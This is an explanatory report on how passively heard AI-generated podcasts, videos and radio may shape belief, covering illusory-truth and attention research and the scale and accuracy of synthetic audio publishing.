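# Passive Consumption of AI-Generated Media and Its Effects on Belief

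## What passive consumption means and how it could change beliefs

Passive consumption of media means hearing or reading material without trying to judge it, often while doing something else. Examples include listening to the radio in the car, podcasts in the kitchen and long videos at bedtime. A growing share of what people hear this way is synthetic media, which is speech, text, sound or video generated wholly or largely by an AI system. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how claims people encounter in passing affect what they later believe. A newer question is whether these effects differ when an AI system writes the script and reads it aloud.

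Suppose a woman is cooking dinner while an AI-narrated history programme plays on her phone. The script includes the claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903. This is false because the race stopped during both world wars, but she is chopping onions and does not react. Three weeks later, a colleague makes the same claim, and she has to decide whether it sounds right.

The cook is invented, but her false claim comes from *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025), which used it in experiments on how chance exposure to a statement affects belief. Programmes like hers do exist. In *AI Generated 'Boring History' Videos Are Flooding YouTube*, a reporter for the technology news site 404 Media describes waking at about three in the morning because the synthetic narrator of a two-hour history video with 2.3 million views had glitched and let out a long shriek. The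 reporter went back to sleep and only later realised that this video and many similar ones were AI-generated. Pete Kelly, who runs the YouTube channel History Time, told the site that such videos are inaccurate and recycle whatever is already online.

### Encoding and scrutiny

What happened in the kitchen depends on encoding and scrutiny, both of which people call "paying attention." Encoding is taking in the meaning of a message so that some of it stays in memory. Scrutiny is asking, while hearing or reading a claim, whether it is true or well argued. The cook can easily do one without the other.

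The distinction between encoding and scrutiny resembles older ones. According to Chaiken (1980), much earlier research followed the psychologist William McGuire in separating reception of a message (attending to it and understanding it) from yielding to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, take a similar distinction from the political scientist John Zaller, in which a voter must receive a message before accepting it. Encoding is close to reception, but scrutiny is not quite the same as yielding. Scrutiny is something the listener does, and it makes yielding less likely when the claim is weak and perhaps more likely when the argument is good.

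"Low attention" can therefore describe three of the four situations below.

| | Scrutiny kept | Scrutiny lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoding kept** | She follows the sentence and wonders about the war years. The claim stays in memory with a doubt attached. | She follows the sentence and goes on chopping. The claim stays in memory with nothing against it. |
| **Encoding lost** | She distrusts the programme and is ready to object, but the extractor fan drowns the sentence. Her doubt has no claim to attach to. | Her mind is on the recipe and the voice is background noise. The claim leaves no trace. |

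The word "passive" is ambiguous in the research literature too. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and sorted them partly by what participants did when they first encountered a statement. Their "passive processing" category covers people who read or heard the statements without having to judge them. Those people belong in the top right cell. Calling a cook with a hot pan "passive" doesn't establish whether she belongs there too or in the bottom row.

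Distraction can keep a listener from encoding a claim or from questioning it, and these two losses should push belief in opposite directions. A claim cannot persuade her if she never encodes it, but it may well do so if she encodes it without questioning it. Mikell and Powell cite a strong version of this idea from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people first believe any idea they entertain and must then do further work to unbelieve it. On that view, a distracted listener believes the claim and never does the further work. There is reason to expect scrutiny to matter even without accepting Gilbert's full proposal. In Ye and colleagues' pooled data, repetition raised a statement's rated truth about a fifth as much among people who had judged its truth when they first encountered it as among people who had processed it passively.

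In *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024) gave some participants a second task to draw their attention away from the trivia claims they were reading. The task was usually to count the vowels in one word of each claim. Before collecting data, the researchers registered the prediction that the task would make repetition more persuasive by distracting people from the question of truth. Instead, repetition became less persuasive in two of three experiments. They attribute this to weaker processing of meaning. In the terms used here, the loss of encoding outweighed the loss of scrutiny. Counting vowels interferes with reading, but chopping onions may not interfere with listening in the same way, so the result could be different for someone who listens while cooking.

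Some invented numbers show how finely the result can hang. Multiply the share of false claims that a listener encodes by the share of encoded claims that she accepts:

- Sitting down and listening closely, she encodes 90 in 100 and accepts a fifth of those, which makes 18 false beliefs.
- Cooking, she encodes 50 and accepts two fifths, which makes 20.
- Cooking while on the phone to her sister, she encodes 10 and accepts half, which makes 5.

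With these figures, mild distraction does slightly more harm than close listening, and heavy distraction does much less. If the cook's encoding were 30 instead of 50, mild distraction would also do less harm than close listening. Whether distraction increases or reduces harm therefore depends on how fast each quantity falls.

### From supply to judgement

McGuire broke persuasion into a longer series of steps. *Improving Health Literacy Responsiveness*, a study of brochures in doctors' waiting rooms, counts thirteen, from exposure through comprehension and storage in memory to a decision to act. Campaign planners use a shortened version to keep their expectations realistic, because some of the audience drops out at every stage, as *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model* points out.

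Six steps affect whether an AI-generated claim playing in the background changes someone's beliefs: supply, exposure, encoding, scrutiny, memory of the source, and later judgement. Supply is the making and publishing of the programme. Kelly complains that someone with AI tools can now do in a day a job that takes him six months. Exposure means the programme plays within earshot, often because a platform's autoplay chose it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that exposure deserves more study than it gets, because widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

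Encoding and scrutiny happen in the few seconds it takes to hear the sentence about the Tour. Over the following days or weeks, the cook may remember the claim but forget where she heard it. Later judgement happens at lunch with her colleague. Scrutiny can also happen at this point, three weeks after she heard the claim, if she looks the race up on her phone. Or she might remember that it came from a synthetic voice in a video she played while cooking, and trust it less.

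### What researchers measure at the end of the chain

Researchers measure that later judgement in several ways, and a result for one measure need not hold for another. Rated truth is the usual measure in research on the illusory truth effect, the tendency to rate a statement as truer if one has encountered it before. Participants see or hear a set of statements, then rate a mixture of old and new ones, and the effect is the difference between the average ratings for old and new statements. Liking is how pleasant or appealing people find something, such as a name, a tune or a presenter's voice, and doesn't involve judging a claim. Attitude is support for a position. Chen and colleagues, for example, asked people to rate on five-point scales how far they agreed with three policies on benefits for undocumented immigrants. Behaviour is what people do, such as signing a petition or giving money.

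A high truth rating doesn't necessarily show that someone believes a statement. Mikell and Powell point out that a repeated sentence may simply feel right because it is familiar, whereas a real belief should affect what else a person accepts. Someone who believes that the Tour de France has run every year since 1903 should also accept that it ran during the world wars. They tested 24 such pairs of statements and found in three experiments that exposure to the first statement shifted ratings of the second, but only slightly. Similarly, the cook might nod when her colleague repeats the line without believing it, but if she does believe it, she could also answer a new question wrongly as a result.

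Effects on attitudes can also differ from effects on actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured how conversations with AI models about real petitions affected both support for the petition and actual signing. Across 15 versions of the conversation, the two effects were almost uncorrelated (0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). A second study, with eight persuasion strategies, found a correlation of 0.18. With so few versions and strategies to compare, the studies could have missed a moderate link. Still, we can't assume that a change in opinion will lead to a similar-sized change in behavior.

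### Reading the numbers

Results on rating scales usually come as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A standard deviation is the typical distance of individual scores from their average. In symbols,

$$g = J \times \frac{M_1 - M_2}{S}$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the averages, $S$ is the standard deviation of the two sets of scores combined, and $J$ is a correction slightly below 1. Take the participants in Ly and colleagues' second experiment who had no secondary task. On a six-point scale, with higher numbers for truer, they gave repeated claims an average of 4.23 and new claims 3.62. The gap is 0.61 points. The combined standard deviation is about 0.81, and 0.61 divided by 0.81 is 0.75; the correction for 46 people brings g to about 0.74.

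That is a large value for this literature. Ye and colleagues' pooled estimate is 0.37, which would be about 0.3 of a point on the same scale. Their estimate is approximate, because they had to estimate missing standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effect sizes, along with many missing correlations. Depending on the values they filled in, the pooled estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44.

Yes-or-no outcomes are reported in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. In Hackenburg and colleagues' second study, a persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points compared with a conversation on a neutral topic. If 10 in every 100 people would have signed anyway, about 30 in 100 would have signed after the persuasive conversation, nearly three times as many.

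Researchers use percentage points both for changes in the share of people who hold a view and for average movement on a 0-to-100 agreement scale, which can be confusing. An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12, or that 12 people in 100 moved from one end of the scale to the other while the rest didn't change. Chen and colleagues report both an average shift and a change in the share of supporters. Three-minute human videos and AI chats each moved their five-point index by about a third of a point, and raised the share of people who supported in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by about 13 percentage points.

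### Whom the experiments test

Almost none of the participants in experiments on AI influence resemble the cook. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports a search for experiments that compared language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, with human persuaders. Twelve comparisons met the criteria, and all of them drew participants from Prolific, MTurk or Lucid, online services that supply paid survey-takers. In seven, people read a single written message, and in the other five they held a typed conversation. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider field similarly and adds that evidence from outside the laboratory is limited.

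Recent studies have mostly tested stronger persuaders in the same setting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6 with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and the AI was more persuasive on both attitudes and real donations. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study talked with the AI for seven minutes on average, and the researchers warn that payment bought "a degree of captive attention". In Chen and colleagues' first study, the median participant typed 98.5 words back to the chatbot, which they could not have done without encoding a good part of the message.

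Research on repetition comes closer to passive consumption because it involves no conversation, and 62 of the 366 effect sizes pooled by Ye and colleagues come from spoken statements. But even there, researchers select for attention. Mikell and Powell recruited 540 people for their third experiment and dropped 65 who failed checks of attention or comprehension. This was sensible for their research question, but it removed the people who were half-listening.

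These results may not all be upper limits on how much the same messages would persuade distracted people. If distraction mainly keeps people from taking in a message, they would be persuaded less than the attentive participants were. But attentive people also have time to think of objections, so a distracted listener who takes in the words without objecting could be persuaded more.

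## How people listen in the background, and how much of what they hear is synthetic

Each week, about half of British adults listen to speech audio such as podcasts or talk radio, and 45% of Americans aged 12 and over listen to or watch a podcast. Many of them do something else at the same time. By spring 2026, about two fifths of newly created podcasts were AI-made. The available audience figures suggest that most of these shows have almost no listeners, although a few have done very well.

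### How much speech people hear

The American figure comes from the Infinite Dial, a long-running survey of digital media use. Edison Research's *U.S. Podcast and Online Audio Consumption Reach Record Highs* (2026) gives the results for January 2026, when the firm surveyed 2,050 people. It reports that 58% had listened to or watched a podcast in the previous month and 45% in the previous week, equivalent to about 167 million and 130 million people. Both figures are records. At some time, 57% have both listened to and watched podcasts.

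In 2025, Pew Research Center asked only about listening and got a lower number, with 54% of US adults saying they had listened to a podcast in the past twelve months. A twelve-month figure should be higher than a one-month figure, so much of the difference probably comes from people who watch podcasts as video, though the two surveys also covered different age groups.

Podcasts have only just overtaken talk radio in listening time. In 2025, they took 40% of the time that Americans aged 13 and over spent on spoken-word audio, against 39% for talk radio, according to Edison data cited by Pew. With music stations included, radio is still almost three times as large as podcasts. It had 61% of time spent with ad-supported audio in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for podcasts, according to figures from the ratings company Nielsen reported in the trade newsletter Podnews' *For 18-34s, time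 with podcasts nears time with radio* (2026). Among people aged 18 to 34, radio's share was 42% and podcasts' was 33%.

Radio leads podcasts by more in Britain. RadioToday's *RAJAR Q3 2026* (2026) reports a record 51 million weekly listeners, and the *Media Nations 2026 UK report* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, puts radio listening at about a billion hours in an average week. The audience-measurement body RAJAR estimates podcast listening at 105 million hours a week, according to Podnews' *More fake shows on the way, as Meta's Muse gets into podcasting* (2026). People in Britain therefore hear between nine and ten hours of radio for each hour of podcasts, and much of that radio is music.

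A fair amount of the speech is news. In the US, 44% of adults told Pew that they at least sometimes get news from radio, and 32% said the same of podcasts. The podcast figure has risen 10 percentage points since 2020. In Ofcom's British data, news and current affairs is the most popular podcast genre, reaching 47% of weekly podcast listeners. Since 27% of adults listen to podcasts weekly, roughly one British adult in eight hears a news podcast in a given week.

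### What else listeners are doing

British surveys differ on what people most often do while listening to podcasts. Housework came first in Ofcom's *Audio Report*, published in 2024, where over three in ten podcast listeners said they did it while listening. Podcasting Today's *YouGov survey says podcast advertising drives action and audio preferred* gives more than four in ten for household chores and a third for commuting. But in RAJAR's autumn 2023 survey of audio habits, which the radio blogger Adam Bowie summarises, working or studying came first, followed by relaxing and travelling, then exercise, hobbies and chores.

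The RAJAR and YouGov surveys probably measure different things. RAJAR's figures for where people hear podcasts (61% at home, 13% in the car, 12% commuting, 8% at work) add up to nearly 100%, so they seem to be shares of listening, while YouGov's are shares of people. Someone who plays podcasts through a whole shift at a desk counts once in YouGov's figures but adds many hours to a survey of listening.

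How much people take in depends partly on which of them is right. Writing an email requires language in a way that wiping a worktop doesn't, so an office worker with a podcast on may take in very little of it. Bowie says he wishes he could work and follow a podcast at the same time.

In cars, people mostly listen to the radio. Radiocentre's *New Ofcom report and MIDAS survey* (2026) reports that live radio accounts for 71% of in-car listening in Britain, online music for 19% and podcasts for 4%. According to Ofcom's *Top trends from our latest audio listening research* (2026), 11.7 million adults now listen to the radio only in the car, up from 2.6 million in 2006. If synthetic speech reaches British drivers in any quantity, it will probably come from radio stations.

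People also told Ofcom that they mainly use music to relax, to lift their mood or as background, and speech to learn things and catch up on news. In an earlier report, quoted in RAIN News' *Spotify, BBC, YouTube win in UK podcast listening*, Ofcom said that speech radio and podcasts are generally seen as a "lean-in" activity that needs more attention than music. Spotify, which sells audio advertising, goes further in a report quoted by the podcast scholar Siobhan McHugh, crediting audio with the "most intentional, engaged moments" in modern media.

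These accounts are compatible with the figures on chores. Someone who wants to learn about the Ottoman Empire may listen while loading the dishwasher, with a motive to follow the words but little opportunity to stop and check them. It is unclear how common this is, because the surveys cover occasions and motives but don't measure attention. Ofcom found that 26% of British podcast listeners let a video podcast play in the background, but that shows only that they aren't looking at the screen.

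### Counting synthetic podcasts

The most quoted measure of how much AI-generated audio is published comes from the Podcast Index, an open directory of podcast feeds. A feed is the file that delivers a show's episodes to listeners' apps, so one feed is roughly one show. Landymore's *Approaching Half of New Podcasts Appear to Be AI Slop* reports that the Index counted 10,871 new feeds over nine days in spring 2026, of which 4,243 (39%) showed signs of being AI-generated.

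The share was higher on one day in April, when the Index listed 45.7% of the past day's new shows as possibly AI-made and 44.6% as "likely legitimate", according to Podnews' *More new AI-generated podcasts than human ones*. The rest presumably fell into the Index's other problem categories, such as spam and phishing. McHugh says new AI shows first outnumbered human ones in April.

The Index uses an AI tool to flag feeds, and the tool's error rates substantially affect the result. Suppose, using rates invented for illustration, that it wrongly flags one in ten human-made feeds and misses one in ten AI-made feeds. A flagged share of 39% would then correspond to a true share of about 36%. If it missed three in ten AI-made feeds instead, the true share would be about 48%. Such a tool might also be unable to detect some synthetic media at all, such as a script that an AI system wrote and a human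 presenter reads aloud.

The number of feeds is also a poor guide to how much audio there is. Inception Point AI, one of the largest AI podcast networks, claimed in 2025 to publish 3,000 episodes a week across 5,000 shows, or less than one per show. Daily News Now, another of the largest, turns local news into short podcasts. It had at least 433 shows and published 11,000 episodes a day, or about 25 per show, according to Indicator's *This AI-generated podcast network publishes 11,000 episodes a day*. Daily News Now therefore put out about 25 times as many episodes as Inception Point with less than a tenth as many feeds.

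Counting episodes would give a better picture of supply, but no one has published the share of episodes that are AI-generated. PodSubs' *Livewire counts about 2.0 million new podcast episodes in October 2026* (2026) gives only a total. If Daily News Now had kept up its pace from earlier in the year, it would have produced about 340,000 episodes in October, a sixth of that total. But the total measures what publishers release, so an episode with no listeners counts as much as a popular one.

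### The rise and fall of Inception Point AI

The best-documented AI podcast company is Inception Point AI, whose chief executive, Jeanine Wright, used to work in Amazon's podcast business. *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (Semafor, September 2025) reported that each episode cost a dollar and took about an hour to generate. An episode made a profit once 20 people had listened, which works out to about five cents of advertising per listener. The company's invented presenters included a nature host called Nigel Thistledown and a food expert called Claire Delish.

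According to TheWrap's *An AI Podcasting Machine Is Churning Out 3,000 Episodes a Week* (2025), AI models searched the internet for promising subjects and suggested them to the company's staff of eight. An employee matched a subject with one of about 120 synthetic presenters, and the software generated the episode. To catch invented facts, the company had several language models check the output against one another. Staff listened to only some episodes before publication, mainly those on what Wright called "hard politics or hard news". After the assassination of the American activist Charlie Kirk, the system generated an episode about it because the network already had a biography series on him, and staff reviewed the Kirk episodes before release.

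The eight people couldn't have reviewed everything the company produced. A reporter for Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, listened to 19 of the company's episodes, which lasted a total of 202 minutes. At that average length, a week's output would run to about 530 hours, and eight people working forty-hour weeks have only 320.

The audio the Indicator reporter heard was poor, with sudden groans, words repeated at random and sentences that made no sense. When the audio worked, the shows restated basic facts in flowery language, much as ChatGPT would if you asked it about a topic and pressed "Read aloud".

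The company kept expanding. Podnews noted that the company released 325 new shows on one Tuesday in April 2026, almost a fifth of all new podcasts that day. It also added twenty shows on health and wellness in less than 75 minutes, with advice on vaccinations, panic attacks and gambling addiction. One of the two AI hosts was called "Dr. Mara Lennox". Wright had told Podnews in 2025 that somebody listened to health content before release. In spring 2026, she said the company had more than 10,000 active shows, including over 2,500 made in the previous three weeks.

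By the end of September the company had only about 300 active shows and was no longer trying to make money from them. Podnews' *Was Inception Point AI just a PR stunt?* (2026) reports that Wright described some of the publicity in an interview as "a PR strategy to get attention". She separately told Podnews that the catalogue "was never a stunt". The company now calls itself Liquid Studios and offers to transform existing material instead of generating shows from nothing.

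The spring figures from the Podcast Index therefore include a great many shows that their maker abandoned within months. They are still a sound record of what was being published at the time, but they are out of date as a guide to what people could be listening to in December 2026.

### What replaced it

Other producers now make AI-generated podcasts too, and the tools have become easier to use. Podnews reported in November 2026 that Muse, an AI assistant that Meta released in September, can research a podcast, record it in artificial voices and host it on Meta's servers. Podnews found more than 20 shows already hosted there. One came from a "Charles Mayfield", supposedly the head of a podcast network, though Podnews doubts that he exists.

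Sport is the other growth area. Podnews' *An AI slopcaster returns* (2026) describes Beatline Sports, a network that one man runs with the stated aim of making a podcast for every sports team in the world. He produces over 2,000 episodes a day, totalling more than a hundred hours of audio, or about three minutes per episode. None discloses the use of AI. In April he was copying popular podcasts wholesale.

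Synthetic speech can also turn up in feeds that people already follow. The comedian Sanderson Jones stopped making his podcast because it earned too little. Podnews' *The cloned podcast that carried on publishing* (2026) reports that someone then took over his account, cloned his voice and kept releasing episodes in which "Jones" said things he never would. The shows earned $1,293 before he got the feed back. In August the National Football League faced accusations of adding AI-generated previews to the feed of a show that had released no episodes since June, according to NBC Sports' *NFL faces AI accusations over new content*. Anyone still subscribed to such a feed can receive the new episodes automatically, without searching for or choosing an AI show. A count of new feeds doesn't include these cases.

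### Video, radio, personal audio and text

Long bedtime history videos are the clearest example of AI-made media designed for people who are only half paying attention. The video with the shrieking narrator has 2.3 million views, far more than the typical AI podcast episode seems to get. View counts for such videos are hard to interpret, though, because a video that autoplays beside a sleeping person can count as a view just as one watched to the end does. A listener who falls asleep ten minutes into a two-hour video also hears only a few of its many claims while awake.

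Radio stations have tried synthetic presenters, sometimes without telling listeners. The Sydney music station CADA broadcast a four-hour weekday show called *Workdays with Thy* for about six months from November 2024 before a journalist revealed that "Thy" was an AI voice. The station's owner had cloned it from an employee. The show had an audience of about 72,000, according to ratings. The voice mostly introduced hip-hop and R&B tracks, so listeners heard few factual claims.

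OFF Radio Kraków, a Polish public station, openly replaced its journalists with three AI presenters in October 2024. One of them conducted an "interview" with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012. The station had planned a three-month experiment but ended it after about a week because of public protest. The Sydney case shows that a synthetic presenter can stay on air for months without most listeners objecting, but two stations are too few to establish a rule about disclosure.

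Personal audio is harder to track because it often never appears in a public directory. TechRadar's *'Podslop' is a real and growing problem* explains that Google's NotebookLM turns documents a user supplies into a conversation between two AI hosts, which the user can interrupt with comments. Quartz reports that Amazon's assistant Alexa Plus makes audio episodes on request from news partners' work. TheWrap mentions that the research-sharing site Academia.edu automatically turns scholars' papers into AI podcasts and lets them opt out afterwards. In most of these cases, the listener has picked the subject and may know the source material, so the audio has more credibility than a stranger's show.

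People also skim a lot of text without judging it. The marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and estimated in October 2025 that AI had written about half of the articles published since late 2024. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the Podcast Index's, since it depends on a detector and counts articles whether or not anyone reads them. Among articles that appear in Google's search results, Graphite put the AI-written share at only about 14%.

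### How accurate the audio is

Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of AI-made podcasts and counted the false statements. The existing checks are mostly reporters' accounts of episodes they chose themselves. Besides Indicator's 19 episodes, Landymore cites a *Telegraph* reporter who heard AI hosts talk gibberish and refer to people they mentioned only once. According to Podnews, the sports site *Awful Announcing* examined Beatline and found mispronounced names and factual errors in almost every episode.

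The only percentage available comes from the *Washington Post*'s internal tests of scripts for a personalised AI podcast. Quartz reports that up to 84% of the scripts failed to meet the newspaper's standards. The paper launched the feature anyway. "Up to" suggests that 84% was the worst of several results, and a script might fail for reasons other than a false statement, so the figure is not an error rate. It is still a poor result for a publisher with professional editors and its own reporting to draw on.

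The most noticeable faults probably do the least harm to listeners' beliefs. In one of Inception Point's Spanish biographies, an AI tool broke into English about eight minutes in and repeatedly asked for clarification. Another ended with "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that". Anyone who hears either has good reason to doubt the rest of the programme. A wrong date read in a steady voice gives no such warning, and synthetic voices have become steadier. Reporters who sample these shows are also more likely to notice a groan than a plausible mistake about a subject they don't know well, so their accounts may understate the errors that can mislead listeners.

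Some AI audio is accurate because it copies human reporting. Indicator found that one Daily News Now show, about Durham, North Carolina, typically published an episode about 15 minutes after a student newspaper posted the matching article. Bill Adair, a journalism professor at Duke University, came across the show while looking for a student's podcast. He first thought a local entrepreneur had made it, and realized it was AI only when he listened and heard the odd mix of stories. Quartz reports that he called it plagiarism. Listeners might form true beliefs about Durham from the show, but it harms the newspaper it copies.

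### The gap between supply and audience

A human presenter with twenty listeners would normally give up, but AI-generated shows cost so little that publishers can flood a directory with them without attracting many listeners. According to Quartz, some hosting companies require no minimum audience for automated advertising, so a podcast about cranberries can make a profit from a handful of people.

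The few available download figures are consistent with this. TheWrap credits Inception Point with 12 million lifetime downloads and at least 175,000 episodes, or about 69 downloads per episode. Beatline's owner reported 158,208 downloads in 30 days. If he released 2,000 episodes a day throughout, that is fewer than three downloads per new episode. By comparison, Airwave, which represents human-made podcasts, gets more than 120 million views and downloads a month. Daily News Now says it reaches "millions of listeners monthly", but Indicator couldn't verify this.

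Inception Point had passed 10 million downloads in the two years to September 2025. If people played every one to the end, and the episodes were as long as those in Indicator's sample, the company's worldwide audience would have listened for an average of about 17,000 hours a week. People in Britain alone spend 105 million hours a week on podcasts, about 6,000 times as much. Even if the company's audience peaked at ten times the average, it would have been a tiny fraction of all listening. The same calculation for Beatline, with three-minute episodes, gives about 1,850 hours a week.

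Survey answers suggest much wider exposure. *30% of Podcast Consumers Have Used AI to Discover Podcasts* (Podnews, 2026), a press release from the trade association Sounds Profitable, reports that 55% of 5,473 US adults said they had encountered fully AI-generated content in at least one medium they use. Among podcast consumers, the figure was 64%. But the question covers every medium, so a single AI video on social media would be enough for a yes. People also had to notice that the content was AI-generated, so anyone who mistook a synthetic narrator for a person would not have counted it.

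Averages also hide the few AI productions that find an audience. *The Thieves Guild*, a fantasy drama with AI voices, has passed a million downloads. The data entrepreneur Adam Levy used AI to generate a podcast about the Epstein files from millions of source documents, and it has passed two million downloads, according to TechRadar. At its November rate, the whole Beatline network would take just over a year to collect that many.

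## What people take in from speech and text they are not attending to

A programme can play within earshot for an hour and leave nothing in the listener's memory. How much it leaves depends on where her attention is. Psychologists have tested cases ranging from people working hard to ignore a voice to people trying to listen whose minds keep wandering.

### A different voice in each ear

*Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech* (Cherry, 1953) provided the model for later tests of ignored speech. Cherry played a recorded message into a listener's right ear and a different message, in the same voice, into the left. The listener had to repeat the right-ear message aloud as it played, a task now called shadowing. Shadowing is meant to keep attention on one message, since a listener who attends to the other is likely to make mistakes. Afterwards, Cherry asked what had been playing in the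 left ear.

Listeners always knew when they had heard normal speech in the unattended left ear. They always noticed a steady tone and nearly always noticed when a woman's voice replaced a man's, but they couldn't report a single word or phrase. When the message switched from English to German, they assumed it had been English throughout. Some mistook speech played backwards for normal speech.

Listeners did process the ignored words to some extent. In another test, Cherry played the same passage to both ears with a long delay between them, then slowly shortened the delay. Nearly everyone eventually recognised that the ignored ear was getting the same words, which they couldn't have done if they had heard those words only as noise. He also found that some people could correctly repeat every word of a message they were attending to and still have little idea what it was about.

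The best-known exception is the listener's own name. In 1959 the psychologist Neville Moray found that people failed to recognise words he had played 35 times in the ear they were ignoring, but about a third of a small group noticed their name there. In a later replication with adults, 29% did. *The Cocktail Party Effect in Children*, by Röer, Guitard and colleagues, reports 29% at about age six, 43% at eight and 25% at nearly twelve. *Acute alcohol intoxication and the cocktail party problem* (Harvey and Beaman, 2021) reports that about half of the participants noticed their name, whether or not they had been drinking, and cites a figure of 3% for older adults.

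Most people in most of these groups missed their own name. They should be even less likely to notice an ordinary sentence about a bicycle race, which has nothing special to draw their attention. Making the sentence alarming may not help them notice it. PsyPost's *The human brain nonconsciously filters out negative spoken words when distracted* describes a study in which distracted people were more likely to notice neutral words than negative ones.

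When people do notice their own name in speech they are ignoring, it briefly draws their attention. In *Attention capture by own name decreases with speech compression*, hearing their name slowed people's sorting of words by more than a tenth of a second, and *Are They Calling My Name?* found that brain activity followed the ignored speech more closely just after the name. A personalised AI programme that addresses its listener by name might therefore briefly attract attention that a broadcast wouldn't. The slowing shrank as the sorting experiment went on, so the effect would probably weaken with repetition.

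### Traces of single words

People may take in more of what they ignore than they can report. In experiments published in 1973, Donald MacKay had listeners repeat aloud ambiguous sentences they heard in one ear, such as one about people throwing stones at a bank, while a single word like "river" or "money" played in the other. When the listeners later chose between two meanings of the sentence, they were more likely to choose the one that matched the ignored word.

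MacKay explained this with a two-stage theory in *Aspects of the Theory of Comprehension, Memory and Attention*. Listeners analyse words superficially even without attention, but they work out how the words relate to one another only in speech they attend to. If he was right, the cook could register "Tour de France" and "every year" without taking in the claim the programme made by connecting them.

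Attempts to repeat the result have been mixed. Newstead and Dennis found in 1979 that the ignored word swayed people when it played alone but not when it was part of a sentence. A lone word after a silence may briefly attract attention, and continuous narration has few such silences. However, the effect may not be limited to isolated words. In an experiment from the year before MacKay's paper, relevant context played softly in one ear changed how people paraphrased ambiguous sentences heard in the other.

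Eich (1984), in *Memory for unattended events*, tested whether people remember ignored words without knowing it. Sixteen students repeated an essay aloud as they heard it in one ear, while word pairs such as "taxi" and "fare" played more quietly in the other, eight times each. In a surprise test, they said they had heard 40% of the words that had played and 38% of words that hadn't, so they were guessing. But when Eich asked them to spell words aloud, they gave the rarer of two sound-alikes ("fare" instead of "fair") 35% of the time if it had played in the ignored ear and 23% of the time if it hadn't.

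The essay ran at only 85 words a minute, about half the pace of ordinary narration, so the students had plenty of time to switch their attention briefly to the other ear. When Wood and colleagues doubled the pace in 1997, the effect on spelling disappeared. But at the faster pace people showed some conscious memory of the ignored words, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had simply stopped switching their attention to them.

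Lachter, Forster and Ruthruff raise the same doubt about the whole literature in *Forty-five years after Broadbent (1958)*. Donald Broadbent had proposed that people process only the physical properties of sounds they aren't attending to. Later researchers rejected this because words people were supposed to be ignoring kept affecting them. Lachter and colleagues reviewed that evidence and found strong reasons to doubt that people had been ignoring the words.

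*The Fate of the Unattended Revisited* (Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent experiment, in which 96 people memorised strings of eight digits on a screen while a synthetic Amazon Alexa voice read out words they had been told to ignore. The words suggested the rarer of two sound-alikes, such as "serial" rather than "cereal". In a later spelling test, people chose the rarer version more often than they did after hearing such words played backwards, even when the voice had read only related words and not the sound-alike itself. Eighty of the 96 hadn't noticed any connection between the two tasks.

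Richardson and colleagues doubt that lapses of attention explain this, because the people whose digit memory suffered most from meaningful speech were no more influenced by it than the rest. This is weak evidence, since digit scores were less than two percentage points lower with meaningful speech than with backwards speech, and the difference varied too much between people to reliably identify those whose attention strayed.

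Still, memorising digits is a better stand-in for chopping onions than shadowing is, because neither memorising nor chopping requires someone to follow the meaning of anything else. That difference seems to matter. In *A multilingual preregistered replication of the semantic mismatch effect on serial recall*, an unexpected word in an ignored sentence disrupted people's memory for a list, so they must have followed the sentence well enough to find the word unexpected. People who are shadowing another message rarely notice such words. A single odd sentence in a dull experiment may also make people curious enough to listen, a possibility that Richardson and colleagues mention.

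### Drifting in and out

Podcast listeners have usually chosen the podcast and want to follow it, but their thoughts wander. *The way we encounter reading material influences how frequently we mind wander* (Varao Sousa, Carriere and Smilek, 2013) compared listening with reading. Students were given three passages of about 1,800 words from Bill Bryson's *A Short History of Nearly Everything*. Each student read one silently, read one aloud and listened to a recording of Bryson reading the third. At random moments, up to ten times per passage, they answered an on-screen question about whether their mind had just been wandering.

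The 211 students in the analysis answered yes 51% of the time when listening, 36% when reading silently and about a quarter of the time when reading aloud. The order was the same in both groups of students, who took part in separate terms.

Listening also produced the worst scores on a ten-question true-or-false test, about six or seven percentage points below silent reading. Guessing gets half of such questions right on average, so if students guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, the drop in what they knew was twice as large, around 13 points. That is close to the 15-point rise in mind wandering. The match could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if students learned normally while paying attention and almost nothing while their minds wandered.

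According to *What breaks the flow of reading?*, readers who drift off go back and reread almost half of the time. Listeners can skip back too, but they seldom do, and it isn't easy with wet hands or while driving. People who skim an article they don't care about may not reread either, so the advantage belongs mostly to readers who want to understand.

Mind-wandering impairs inference as well as memory for facts. *Reconsidering the Mind-Wandering Reader* reports that readers whose minds wandered during the Sherlock Holmes story *The Red-Headed League* were worse at drawing inferences about the plot. Checking a claim often requires a similar inference. To doubt that the Tour de France has run every year since 1903, the cook has to connect that claim with the two world wars, which it doesn't mention. As her attention drifts, she might therefore lose the ability to question a claim while she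 can still remember it.

In a 2010 classroom study by Daniel and Woody, students who learned about a scientific subject from a 22-minute podcast did worse on a quiz two days later than students who read the same material as an article. The listeners averaged 59% and the readers 81%, although both groups spent about the same amount of time on the material. The two-day delay may have widened the gap, and so may the readers' freedom to slow down at difficult passages.

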